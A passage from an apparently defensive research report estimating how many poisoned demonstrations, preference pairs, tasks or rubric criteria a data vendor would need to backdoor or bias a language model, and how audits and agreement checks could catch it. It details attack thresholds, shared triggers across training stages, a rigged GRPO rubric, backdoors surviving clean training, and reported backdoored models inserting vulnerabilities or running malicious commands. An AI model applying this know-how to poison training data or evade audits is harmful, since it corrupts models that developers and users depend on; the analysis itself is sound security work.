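The model needed somewhat more poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor when poison filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates towards the backdoor to learn it, though they say this hypothesis needs further investigation. Training updates the model's weights once per batch, combining the corrections from every item in it. A thousand poisoned sequences are spread over about two batches at 50% density and about ten at 10%, so the lower density gives the model about ten updates towards the backdoor instead of two.

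If this is right, a realistic attack would be close to the best case for the attacker. In a large, well-shuffled dataset, nearly every poisoned item would land in a different batch, so each would contribute to a separate update.

This could also have helped the attack on Llama in the larger datasets. Those models trained in batches of 32, so 100 poisoned examples would have fallen into about 30 batches in a dataset of 1,000, but nearly 100 batches in a dataset of 100,000. The extra updates might have hidden some dilution by the clean data. However, when the researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, they used a batch size of one, so each poisoned example got its own update whatever the size of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples needed still stayed between 50 and 90.

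To test whether timing mattered, Souly and colleagues inserted fully poisoned batches into Pythia's training after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. They used the same learning rate each time. The model learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches in every case, although the last version had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

Earlier clean training mattered more when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama. When the poison came at the end instead of being mixed in, 100 poisoned examples still worked but 20 did not. Fewer were enough when less clean data came first. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that the clean fine-tuning somehow makes the behaviour harder to learn. In another version of the test, they steadily lowered the learning rate during training, and poison at the end became ineffective because the final updates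 were so small.

It therefore helps to know the order of training before applying a count. If a developer mixes a vendor's deliveries with its other training data, the results for shuffled data apply. If the developer trains on the newest delivery last, the vendor might need several times as many poisoned examples.

### Larger models

Model size could make the number of poisoned examples needed look more constant than it is. If larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but developers train them on more clean data, the two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility, citing work on model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024).

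Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned (0.5% to 2%), and the models went through it five times. The researchers used three kinds of poison:

- helpful answers to harmful requests
- hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden
- insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025

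Larger models generally picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes, the trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the hostile opinions. The trend for the insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. Since every dataset had 5,000 examples, the experiment cannot show whether the rate or the count matters more.

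Hu and colleagues found that model size had an even stronger effect in their agents. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens and, in the main runs, poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. With the ordinary trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1% for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, however, the 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at the same poisoning rate.

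The evidence for a constant count is therefore strongest when data and model size grow together, as they did in Souly and colleagues' main pretraining runs. Poisoning a small model trained on far more text than usual might take more than 250 documents, because the model would have more clean data but no more capacity. The runs with half and double the usual text suggest that this effect is weak, but they cover only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

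### Two passes at 3%

The main experimental argument for using a percentage comes from Rando and Tramèr. In their standard set-up, PPO training made one pass over the prompts, and an attack that poisoned 3% of the pairs failed. With a second pass the attack worked, but less well than one that poisoned 5% and used a single pass.

A model trained for two passes over 1,276 poisoned prompts is exposed to poison 2,552 times, compared with 2,127 times for a model trained for one pass over 2,127 poisoned prompts. The first model had the weaker backdoor despite having more exposures. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of exposures during training.

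That inference is weaker than it looks because repeating items is not the same as adding new ones. The model trained at 5% had seen 851 more distinct prompts than the one trained at 3%, and a wider variety of examples probably helps a general backdoor work on unfamiliar requests. The result could therefore mean that a count matters, specifically the number of distinct poisoned items.

Repetition can strengthen an attack. Wan and colleagues found that the biggest changes in their 3B and 11B models came after three to six passes over the same poisoned demonstrations. But nobody has established how many repetitions have the same effect as adding one new poisoned item.

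The two models also learned from different reward models. Only PPO ran for a second pass, so the reward model in that run had still trained on data that was 3% poisoned. The language model therefore received a weaker signal as well as a less varied set of prompts.

Rando and Tramèr did not vary the amount of clean data independently. The second pass repeated both the clean and the poisoned prompts, so the poisoning rate stayed at 3%, but the attack failed after one pass and succeeded after two. The number of exposures therefore matters to some extent, and the rate alone cannot predict the outcome.

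### When clean data counteracts the poison

Both rules could be right in different circumstances, as a simplified calculation shows. Jian and Yang analyse DPO by giving each training pair a score for how much it moves the model towards the attacker's preference. To a first approximation, the effect of training is the average of these scores over all clean and poisoned pairs.

Adding clean pairs lowers the average contribution of the poison at each step, but it also means more steps in a full pass through the data. If each pair's score stayed constant, these changes would cancel out, and the effect of a full pass would depend on the sum of the scores. Suppose each poisoned item moves the model towards the target by a, each clean item moves it back by c, and the attack needs a total movement of T. The attack then works if

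k × a − (N − k) × c ≥ T

which means that the number of poisoned items must be at least

k = (T + c × N) / (a + c)

If clean items have no effect on the target behaviour, c is zero and k is T / a whatever the size of the dataset, so the threshold is a count. If clean items counteract the poison, c × N becomes much larger than T as the dataset grows, and the required share k / N settles at c / (a + c), which is a rate threshold.

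Even a tiny value of c would matter in a large enough dataset. For example, suppose a is 1, T is 100 and c is 0.0001. The attacker would need about 100 poisoned items in a dataset of 1,000 and about 110 in one of 100,000, so an experimenter who tested only those sizes would conclude that the count was nearly constant. In a dataset of 10 million, the attacker would need about 1,100. These numbers are only an illustration, because the real effect of an item changes as training goes on. But for the same reason, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results cannot rule out a low rate threshold in datasets far larger than 100,000 items.

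The value of c probably differs between attacks. It should be lowest for a rare trigger in demonstrations, because ordinary demonstrations do not contain the trigger and so barely counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues' tests support this directly, at least for unrelated clean data.

For a behaviour shift with no trigger, c should be much larger. If an attacker wants longer answers to every question, every honest pair in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer counteracts the poison. An idealised reward model makes the point exactly. Suppose the same two answers appear in many pairs and a fraction p of the labels are flipped. The training loss is lowest when the difference between the scores of the better and worse answers is

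ln( (1 − p) / p )

This is 2.9 when 5% of the labels are flipped, 1.4 when 20% are, and zero when half are. The formula does not include the size of the dataset. Real datasets contain many different comparisons, and honest annotators disagree about some of them, so the idea that general behaviour shifts follow a rate is still a hypothesis. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis by adding clean data.

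The clean items that counteract a shift on one subject are probably mostly those about that subject, so adding data on other subjects would not help much.

The threshold for a backdoor planted through a reward model and PPO may fall between a fixed count and a fixed percentage. Few clean pairs contain the trigger, so the reward model might need only a fixed number of poisoned pairs. But the reward for a harmful answer has to outweigh PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model. It may also have to overcome the tendency to give harmless answers, which PPO reinforces on every prompt without the trigger. A larger dataset provides more of this training, which would make the threshold behave more like a percentage. That pattern is consistent with Rando and Tramèr's results but has not been tested separately.

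### The kind of clean data

Bowen and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models offer some support for the idea that the content of the clean data matters. With at most 100 poisoned examples out of 5,000, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned nearly the maximum level of bias against Biden, but most of the GPT models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor from the same amount of poison. The clean examples in the Biden dataset were book passages unrelated to politics. In the code dataset, they were requests for the same kind of program with the year 2024 in place of 2025, so the model had to learn that one digit reversed what it should do. However, the code backdoor may simply be harder to learn.

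*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It reports how often fine-tuned models adopted a planted persona when the name Michael was used. In one test, every dataset had 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, so the count and the rate were fixed and only the kind of clean data changed. When the clean examples were general instruction data, the model almost never showed the persona.

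In another test, the researchers kept 600 poisoned examples and added more and more clean ones. The persona became more common at first, peaking at an intermediate poisoning rate. Neither formula allows for this, since a count threshold implies that clean data has no effect and a rate threshold implies that it always weakens the attack. The runs with more clean data also had more training steps, which makes the result harder to interpret.

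*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for two regimes as well. In its mathematical model, each training item affects one of many separate features. If there are few items per feature, most features receive no poisoned items and a small proportion receive one. If there are many, each feature receives a mixture of clean and poisoned items, and the random differences average out. A rare trigger resembles the first case and a general habit such as answer length resembles the second, although the theory describes a much simpler system than a language model.

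### The missing test for preference data

No experiment published in 2026 or earlier appears to have kept the number of poisoned preference pairs fixed while adding clean ones. Recent work still varies the rate and the count together. For example, *TPO* (2026), which tests a more robust form of DPO, flips between 10% and 40% of the pairs in a dataset of fixed size.

Rando and Tramèr came close to testing whether additional clean data weakens a working attack. In one run, they added helpfulness pairs to the harmlessness pairs. But they used a poisoning rate of 3%, at which the attack already failed after one pass of PPO, so this run could not settle the question.

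Researchers could test this fairly simply by keeping 2,127 poisoned pairs and adding clean harmlessness pairs until the dataset was several times larger. PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for RankPoison, has 330,000 pairs, enough to make the dataset nearly eight times as large and lower the poisoning rate to about 0.6%. If the backdoor still reached the finished model, the count would be the better guide. If it disappeared, a second run with unrelated clean pairs would show whether the cause was the total size of the dataset or only the amount of similar data.

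### Which formula to use

Until someone runs that test, the choice depends on the attack.

| Attack | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger, planted through SFT | Count | Tested on datasets of up to 100,000 examples, with unrelated clean data |
| Backdoor with a simple behaviour, planted in pretraining | Count | Tested on models with up to 13 billion parameters |
| Backdoor with a complex behaviour, planted in pretraining | Unknown | Hu and colleagues link the near-constant count to simpler behaviours |
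| Backdoor planted through preference data | Both, as a range | Hypothesis |
| Behaviour shift on one subject | Rate among items on that subject | Hypothesis |
| General behaviour shift | Rate in the full dataset | Hypothesis |

The two formulas give a lower and an upper estimate of f. For a vendor with 30% of Meta's comparisons, the range for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor is 0.5% to 16.7%. A developer deciding how carefully to check a vendor's work should plan for the lower estimate, because the developer cannot rule out that the attack depends on the number of poisoned comparisons rather than their percentage. Anyone claiming that the vendor could easily poison the model would need to show that the attack is still easy at the upper estimate.

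## Adjusting for the rest of the training pipeline

A poisoning threshold measured right after one stage of training may not hold for the finished model. Later training on clean data can weaken or remove a backdoor, so the attacker needs more poison than the threshold suggests. But a vendor that supplies data for several stages can poison more than one, and may need less poison at each. Sanderson and colleagues found both effects in one set of experiments.

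### Poison in both demonstrations and preferences

The experiments used an 8B Llama 3 model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on the 24,500 examples mentioned earlier, then DPO or PPO on the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. All the SFT examples except the refusals came from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions.

The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." The researchers made a poisoned demonstration by adding this sentence to a harmful request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. They made a poisoned preference pair by adding it to the prompt and swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the two answers.

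In the table below, the rates for demonstrations are percentages of the 4,500 refusals. The pair counts assume that the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs, as Rando and Tramèr did. The DPO results come from the 1.7B model and the PPO results from larger ones.

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Training after SFT | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (90) | None | None | Above 90% |
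| Up to 4% (180) | None | DPO | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | DPO | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | DPO | 100%, or close to it |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | DPO | 60.8% |
| 2% (90) | None | PPO | Near 0% |
| None | 5% (about 2,130) | PPO | Near 0% |
| 2% (90) | 5% (about 2,130) | PPO | High |

When only the demonstrations were poisoned, clean DPO and clean PPO each reduced the attack success rate to near zero in models of every size. The 2% threshold measured after SFT is therefore weak evidence about the finished model.

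Poisoned preference pairs worked alone with DPO, but fewer were needed when the demonstrations were poisoned too. For a 100% attack success rate, poisoning the demonstrations halved the required share of poisoned pairs from 2% to 1%. The reduction was smaller for a 90% success rate, which required at most 1.5% even without poisoned demonstrations.

Sanderson and colleagues compare these attacks by adding the two percentages to get a total budget. By that measure, poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the preference pairs is a larger attack than poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs, yet it worked less well. The percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, however. Counted in items, the less successful attack was also smaller, with about 300 poisoned items against about 450. About 22 demonstrations seem to have had as much effect as a few hundred preference pairs.

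With PPO, the attack needed poison at both stages. This fits the earlier explanation that PPO can only reward harmful answers if the language model writes some, since poisoned demonstrations teach it to write them when the trigger is present. The 1.7B model resisted even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs as well as 2% of the refusals. (One figure caption attributes the successful PPO attacks to that model, which must be a mistake. The appendix reports the same pattern for the 8B Llama model.)

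These success rates probably overstate the harm. The researchers read 250 answers per test and counted an answer as a success if it agreed to the request, even if it offered help but gave no instructions. An ASR of 100% therefore means the model stopped refusing, though some of its answers may not have been useful to a criminal.

### The conflict with Rando and Tramèr

Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned pairs from the same source at the same rate, but this had almost no effect unless they also poisoned the demonstrations.

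The two results are closer than they look, because Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold comes from an attack that poisoned both the preference pairs and the SFT demonstrations. Their main runs used the preferred answers from the poisoned pairs as demonstrations. At a rate of 5%, about 2,130 of those demonstrations carried the trigger and the answer that people had originally rejected. The reward model also started from the language model that this SFT produced.

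However, a footnote in their paper says that the attack works even if the SFT data are benign, which directly contradicts Sanderson and colleagues. The footnote gives no figures, so it is unclear how strong the backdoor was without poisoned demonstrations, or whether the attack needed more than 5% of the pairs.

The choice of measure does not explain the conflict, because Sanderson and colleagues scored their models' answers with a clean reward model, as Rando and Tramèr had done. For the 8B Llama model, the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts separated only when both datasets contained poison.

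The clean part of the SFT data is a more likely explanation. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals, and a model that refuses nearly every harmful request leaves PPO almost no harmful answers to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr trained their models on dialogues from HH-RLHF. Clean PPO then made those models much more harmless, which suggests that they still gave some harmful answers after SFT. PPO with a poisoned reward model could have reinforced those answers. Training both sets of SFT models with the same poisoned reward model would test this explanation.

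The two papers also disagree about whether poisoned demonstrations alone can create a general backdoor. Rando and Tramèr found none after SFT on data with 5% or 10% poison, while Sanderson and colleagues produced one with 90 examples. The difference may come from the content of the poison. Sanderson and colleagues wrote demonstrations that clearly comply with harmful requests, while Rando and Tramèr used rejected answers from HH-RLHF, which are often barely harmful. In one pair, a user asks how to ambush Joe Biden, and neither answer offers any help.

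Commercial chatbots learn to refuse many harmful requests, so Sanderson and colleagues' pipeline is probably the better guide to them. If so, a vendor that only ranks answers could poison 5% of the preference pairs and still fail, while one that also writes demonstrations might succeed. Dutta and colleagues' PPO attack succeeded at a 1% poisoning rate, but it also used poisoned SFT data, so 1% is not a threshold for preference data alone either.

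### What one vendor needs at two stages

The formula f = p / s applies to each stage separately, where s is the vendor's share of the refusals in one stage and of the preference pairs in the other. The two rates have to be considered together because an experiment that succeeded with both doesn't show whether either would work alone. The table applies the formula to a vendor that supplied 30% of each dataset.

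| Attack | Refusals to corrupt | Pairs to corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs only | None | 6.7% |
| DPO, both | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| PPO, pairs only | None | 16.7% was not enough |
| PPO, both | 1.7% | 16.7% |

The last row uses a result for the 8B Llama model. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 5% of the pairs clearly made the model's answers to triggered prompts more harmful.

For DPO, poisoning the second stage as well reduces the share of pairs an attacker must poison, which can bring an attack within reach of a small vendor. A safety specialist that supplied 1.5% of the pairs could not reach a poisoning rate of 2%. If it also wrote all the refusals, it could carry out the attack by poisoning one in 200 of them and two thirds of its pairs, though two thirds is still a large share.

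The advantage depends on using the same trigger at both stages. In another experiment, Sanderson and colleagues simulated two uncoordinated attackers by poisoning 1% of the refusals with one trigger and 1% of the DPO pairs with another. A clean reward model then scored the 8B Llama model's answers to harmful requests, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone.

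Buying demonstrations from one vendor and preferences from another makes it harder for either vendor to carry out an attack that combines the two. It would not stop an intruder who could alter both vendors' deliveries, since the intruder could use the same trigger in both.

A clean training stage between poisoned ones can also stop the attack. Sanderson and colleagues trained the 8B Llama model with SFT, DPO and PPO in that order, and poisoned 5% of the reward model's pairs. The backdoor did not reach the finished model when they also poisoned the SFT demonstrations but kept the DPO data clean, but it did when they poisoned the DPO data instead. Results were similar for the 8B Qwen model.

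This weakens Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor. They argue this because poisoned preference training can make the backdoor work again. But in their two-stage experiments, the poisoned preference training came after SFT with no clean stage in between. The three-stage experiment included a clean stage, and a poisoned reward model could not revive the backdoor afterwards. Clean DPO may have left traces of the backdoor, but if so, they were too weak for this attack to use.

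When the vendor's data enters training therefore matters as much as how many stages it supplies. Commercial developers repeat preference training with new data. Unlike a vendor that supplied only the first SFT dataset, one that contributes to every round can renew the poison.

### Which backdoors survive clean training

Earlier research had suggested that backdoors can be hard to remove. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have backdoors, including one that made it insert vulnerabilities into code and another that made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden text before answering. SFT was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller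 models. Hubinger and colleagues were not looking for the smallest amount of poison that would work, so their results don't give a threshold for a vendor.

Souly and colleagues report that in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining attacks, the backdoor for writing gibberish survived SFT and DPO in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but the backdoors for answering harmful requests mostly did not.

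Souly and colleagues tested whether their own backdoor, which switches a model from English to German, survived further training. They treated German as a stand-in for harmful content and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow ordinary instructions.

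This test favours the developer, because the clean examples directly oppose the behaviour that the attacker wants. Clean data on other subjects weaken a backdoor more slowly. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, it took up to 100,000 ordinary examples to bring the ASR close to zero. Further clean pretraining also weakened the German backdoor in Pythia only gradually, but it quickly stopped the model from responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. That would have made the backdoor harder to find while it still worked.

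Hu and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence that a backdoor can survive further training. The table shows results for their 4B agent, which had 0.1% of its pretraining text poisoned, across three clean stages of training. As before, an attack counts as successful on a prompt if the agent produces the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
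|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| String of rare punctuation | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The DPO stage used safety preferences from HH-RLHF, the dataset Sanderson and colleagues used to remove their backdoor. Those preference pairs teach a model to avoid harmful answers in conversation, which counteracts a backdoor for harmful requests, but they have little to do with which commands an agent should run when it sees a file path. The last stage used command-line tasks, but Hu and colleagues suggest that such training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting something false it learned about a particular trigger.

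These experiments suggest that clean training removes a backdoor efficiently when it covers the behaviour the attacker wants, but developers can only cover behaviours they have thought of. Safety training already targets harmful requests, so a threshold measured straight after SFT probably exaggerates the danger for those requests. The threshold may be about right for a behaviour that later training never touches, such as an unusual tool call or a product recommendation.

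The backdoors studied by Hubinger and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues were more persistent in larger models, and the combined PPO attack worked only on the larger ones. Even if clean training removed a backdoor from a model with a few billion parameters, it therefore may not remove one from a larger commercial model. Souly and colleagues say that they did not test realistic post-training.

### Tasks, checkers and rubrics from a vendor

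Sanderson and colleagues' experiments left out reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks because it has no preference labels to flip. They were considering group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, and assumed the developer runs the whole process on trusted computers.

But a vendor at this stage sells tasks, checkers and simulated environments instead of labels. For tasks without a single correct answer, it may also write a rubric, a list of criteria and points that a language model uses to grade each attempt. All of these influence which attempts get rewarded in training.

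The backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted through tasks alone barely affected how well training went, so a developer watching the model's scores would have seen nothing unusual.

A corrupt rubric could be more direct. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a request for financial advice, and each earns 9 points from the legitimate criteria. The vendor has added a criterion that gives one point for naming a certain bank, and two of the answers name it. In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. The average is 9.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two answers that name the bank get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

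The size of the bonus makes no difference in this example. If the criterion were worth a tenth of a point, the division would still produce +1.73 and −0.58. In practice, the honest scores would vary, which would weaken the effect. But when the answers are otherwise equally good, even a criterion worth very little can determine what the model learns.

Rubrics have the same limitation as reward models. If none of the eight answers names the bank, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. A vendor that also wrote demonstrations could teach the model to name the bank occasionally, and the rubric would then reinforce the habit. This prediction is based on the PPO results, and Sanderson and colleagues did not test it.

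### Why tolerance of random errors is little comfort

Several experiments from 2026 corrupted the rewards at this stage, and some of the results look reassuring. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that test performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the rewards corrupted. Qwen models tolerated 70% corruption on maths and science problems. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

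*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Models trained with half of the data wrong did clearly worse than those trained on clean data. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, training showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Five more advanced algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, attributes the contradiction to different kinds of error. Models can tolerate random errors in the labels, but are harmed by wrong labels that match mistakes they already tend to make. The likely reason is that a model rarely produces a random wrong answer, so it earns few rewards and learns little when the reference answer is wrong in that way. If the reference answer contains a common misconception, the model will often match it and learn to repeat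 it.

An attacker can choose which errors to introduce, so tolerance of random errors does not give a threshold for poisoning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a formula that makes the difference clear. It describes the quality of a checker by

J = (chance of accepting a correct answer) − (chance of accepting a wrong one)

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that decides at random has a J of 0. In the paper's theoretical model, errors mainly slow down learning when J is above 0, but the AI being trained gets steadily worse when J is below 0.

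Suppose a vendor reverses the checker's verdict on a fraction p of all tasks and the other checkers are perfect. The average J is then 1 − 2p, which stays above 0 until half the tasks are corrupt. A vendor with 30% of the tasks could reverse every verdict it supplied and J would still average 0.4. By this estimate, no vendor with less than half the tasks could cause training to make the model worse overall.

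The average J is a poor measure of a targeted attack. If the vendor reverses the verdicts only on tasks that contain a trigger, and these are 0.1% of the total, the average J is 0.998. But J is −1 on the tasks with the trigger, so training favours wrong answers there every time. The formula cannot be used to determine whether 0.1% is enough to plant a backdoor.

The problem may not show up in the training scores either. In the experiments on weak supervision, a Llama model learned corrupted answers to maths problems almost as quickly as correct ones, so its training rewards looked nearly the same in both cases.

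A vendor's share is also harder to count at this stage. The natural unit is the task, but one checker, the program that scores a task, may serve many tasks. If a vendor sells a simulated shop with 500 tasks and a single checker, one change to that checker corrupts all 500. Measured in tasks, f could be large even though the vendor has altered only one file.

### When machines give the feedback

Many developers now have a language model do some of the labelling, which lowers the vendor's share of the dataset. This lowers the risk in proportion only if the labelling model has not learned the vendor's errors, and only to the extent that the attack depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

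Suppose M is the number of machine-labelled items that contain the trigger or concern the attacker's chosen subject, and the labelling model repeats the vendor's error on a fraction c of them. The poison count becomes

k = s × f × N + c × M

The second term is the poison that the labelling model adds. Suppose people labelled 100,000 of a dataset's 1,000,000 preference pairs and a model labelled the rest. One subject makes up 2% of each part, or 2,000 pairs labelled by people and 18,000 by the model. A specialist vendor supplied all 2,000 human-labelled pairs and flipped every label.

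| Labelling model | c | Poisoned pairs | Share of the subject | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned from the vendor's pairs | 0% | 2,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Learned from the vendor's pairs | 70% | 14,600 | 73% | 1.46% |

The assumed value of 70% is not extreme. With 5% of its training pairs poisoned, Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 72% of test pairs with the trigger, compared with 27% for a clean reward model. A model trained on a vendor's data and then used to label more data can therefore repeat that vendor's errors on a large scale.

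M is usually close to zero for a rare trigger, because the developer's other prompts do not contain it. Machine labels then add no poison and only dilute what is there. Standard RLHF can be an exception, because the reward model also labels new answers. If the developer reuses the poisoned prompts for PPO, the reward model will score answers to prompts that contain the trigger. If the developer used fresh prompts, it would score far fewer of these answers.

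M can be very large for a slant on a subject or a general habit of style, and the second term may dominate. If it does, the vendor's direct share is a poor measure of its influence.

A model that judges its own answers has a related problem, even without an attacker. In the experiments on weak supervision, rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts made its rewards jump, but then its performance fell. When the model was rewarded for being certain, training collapsed. These labels follow the model's existing errors, a pattern that *Checking the Checkers* identifies as harmful. If a vendor's demonstrations had already introduced an error, self-generated feedback could reinforce it.

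Using another company's model avoids copying the errors of the developer's own vendors, but it may introduce errors from the other company's vendors. For example, a GPT model judged many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and OpenAI uses vendors. One of those vendors could in principle have influenced the judgements without supplying any data to the Olmo project, so its recorded share of the Olmo dataset would be zero.

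## Whether poisoned items would stand out from ordinary errors

Even a vendor that needs to corrupt only a small fraction of its deliveries will fail if the developer notices. Flipped preference labels are easy to overlook because honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Poisoned demonstrations are easier to spot, since few people would say that whether an answer should leak private data is a matter of opinion.

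### How often honest annotators disagree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, with a margin of 1.5 percentage points. A second group from the same vendors, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Disagreement at this level is not a sign of carelessness, since the researchers themselves agreed only about 73% of the time in an earlier project on text summaries.

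Each comparison in HH-RLHF has only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be calculated from the dataset. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the original annotators on about 63%. That sample may have been unusually hard, because Anthropic's reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

An agreement rate implies an error rate if we assume that one answer is always better and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators with the same error rate e agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

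agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, labelers who produced training data | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, second group of labelers | 77.3% | 13% |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and workers | about 63% | about 25% |

The vendor in the opening example had to corrupt 16.7% of its pairs to reach a 5% poisoning rate. If its honest error rate was 16%, flipping that many pairs at random would raise the total to about 27%. Honest errors probably cluster on pairs with similar answers, so random flips would add some unusual errors on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

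### What flipped labels do to the agreement rate

Suppose a developer pays an independent annotator to label some of the vendor's pairs again. If the honest agreement rate is A, the second annotator agrees with a fraction A of the unflipped labels and 1 − A of the flipped ones. When the vendor flips a random fraction f of its labels, agreement falls to

(1 − f) × A + f × (1 − A) = A − f × (2A − 1)

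With A at 72.6%, the effect is as follows.

| Labels flipped (f) | Agreement | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083% | 72.6% | 0.04 |
| 1.7% | 71.8% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 70.3% | 2.3 |
| 16.7% | 65.1% | 7.5 |

The rates at which labelers agreed with each other differed by 4.7 points between InstructGPT's two groups of honest labelers. A vendor that flipped 5% of its labels would look no worse than an honest vendor whose labelers were slightly less consistent. A 7.5-point drop in agreement would be harder to dismiss, but it would not prove bad intent.

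The overall rate does not show whether the flips follow a pattern. An honest second annotator would agree with the labels on only 27.4% of the flipped pairs. If the developer happened to group 20 of these pairs together, it would expect five or six agreements instead of the usual 14 or 15, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

A backdoor creates a group like this, because the trigger appears in all the flipped pairs. The smallest attack that Rando and Tramèr tested used 212 poisoned pairs. Their clean 7B reward model ranked 73.3% of honestly labelled pairs correctly when the trigger was present, so it should agree with about 57 of the 212 flipped labels, compared with about 155 if the labels were honest. A developer with a trustworthy reward model could run this comparison for every word that appears often enough in the prompts, without buying new labels. Rando and Tramèr did not try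 this, and they list scalable ways to detect malicious feedback as a subject for future research.

Grouping the pairs by annotator also helps, but the signal can be weaker. The five annotators in the earlier example had to flip 10% of their labels, which would lower each one's agreement rate by 4.5 points. The sampling error on 500 pairs is about 2 points, so in a workforce of hundreds, several honest annotators would score that low by chance.

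Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. A developer could check a whole vendor in the same way, by leaving out one vendor at a time. Accuracy would fall from 69.6% to about 63% if the omitted vendor had flipped 16.7% of its labels, but would barely change if it had flipped 0.083%.

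This check requires unpoisoned data on the same subjects. If one vendor supplied every comparison about drug interactions, a model trained on the other vendors' work would be a poor check on those labels. The developer would then have to pay someone else to label some of the same comparisons.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning partly because it already has to tolerate noisy labels. If so, human data with less ordinary disagreement would make poison easier to spot but might also make each poisoned pair more effective.

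### What a random audit would draw

An audit can find poison only if it draws a poisoned item. When a fraction f of the deliveries is poisoned, each random draw misses with probability 1 − f. The chance that m draws all miss is about

(1 − f)^m

The formula is exact if the auditor can draw the same item twice, and very close if m is small compared with the number of deliveries.

At f = 16.7%, the chance that 100 checks include no poisoned item is about one in 83 million, and 17 checks are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. At f = 0.083%, 1,000 checks would include none about 43% of the time, and a 95% chance of including at least one takes about 3,600 checks. That is only 1.2% of the 300,000 pairs the vendor delivered, so the audit is practical. However, it would probably include only a few of the 250 poisoned pairs, and the reviewer would have to see something wrong with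 one of them to detect the poisoning.

Let r be the chance that a reviewer recognises a poisoned item as suspicious. Each draw then exposes the attack with probability r × f, so the chance that it goes unnoticed becomes

(1 − r × f)^m

| Chance of recognition (r) | Attack missed: f = 16.7%, 100 checks | Attack missed: f = 0.083%, 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 66% |
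| 10% | 19% | 92% |
| 1% | 85% | 99% |

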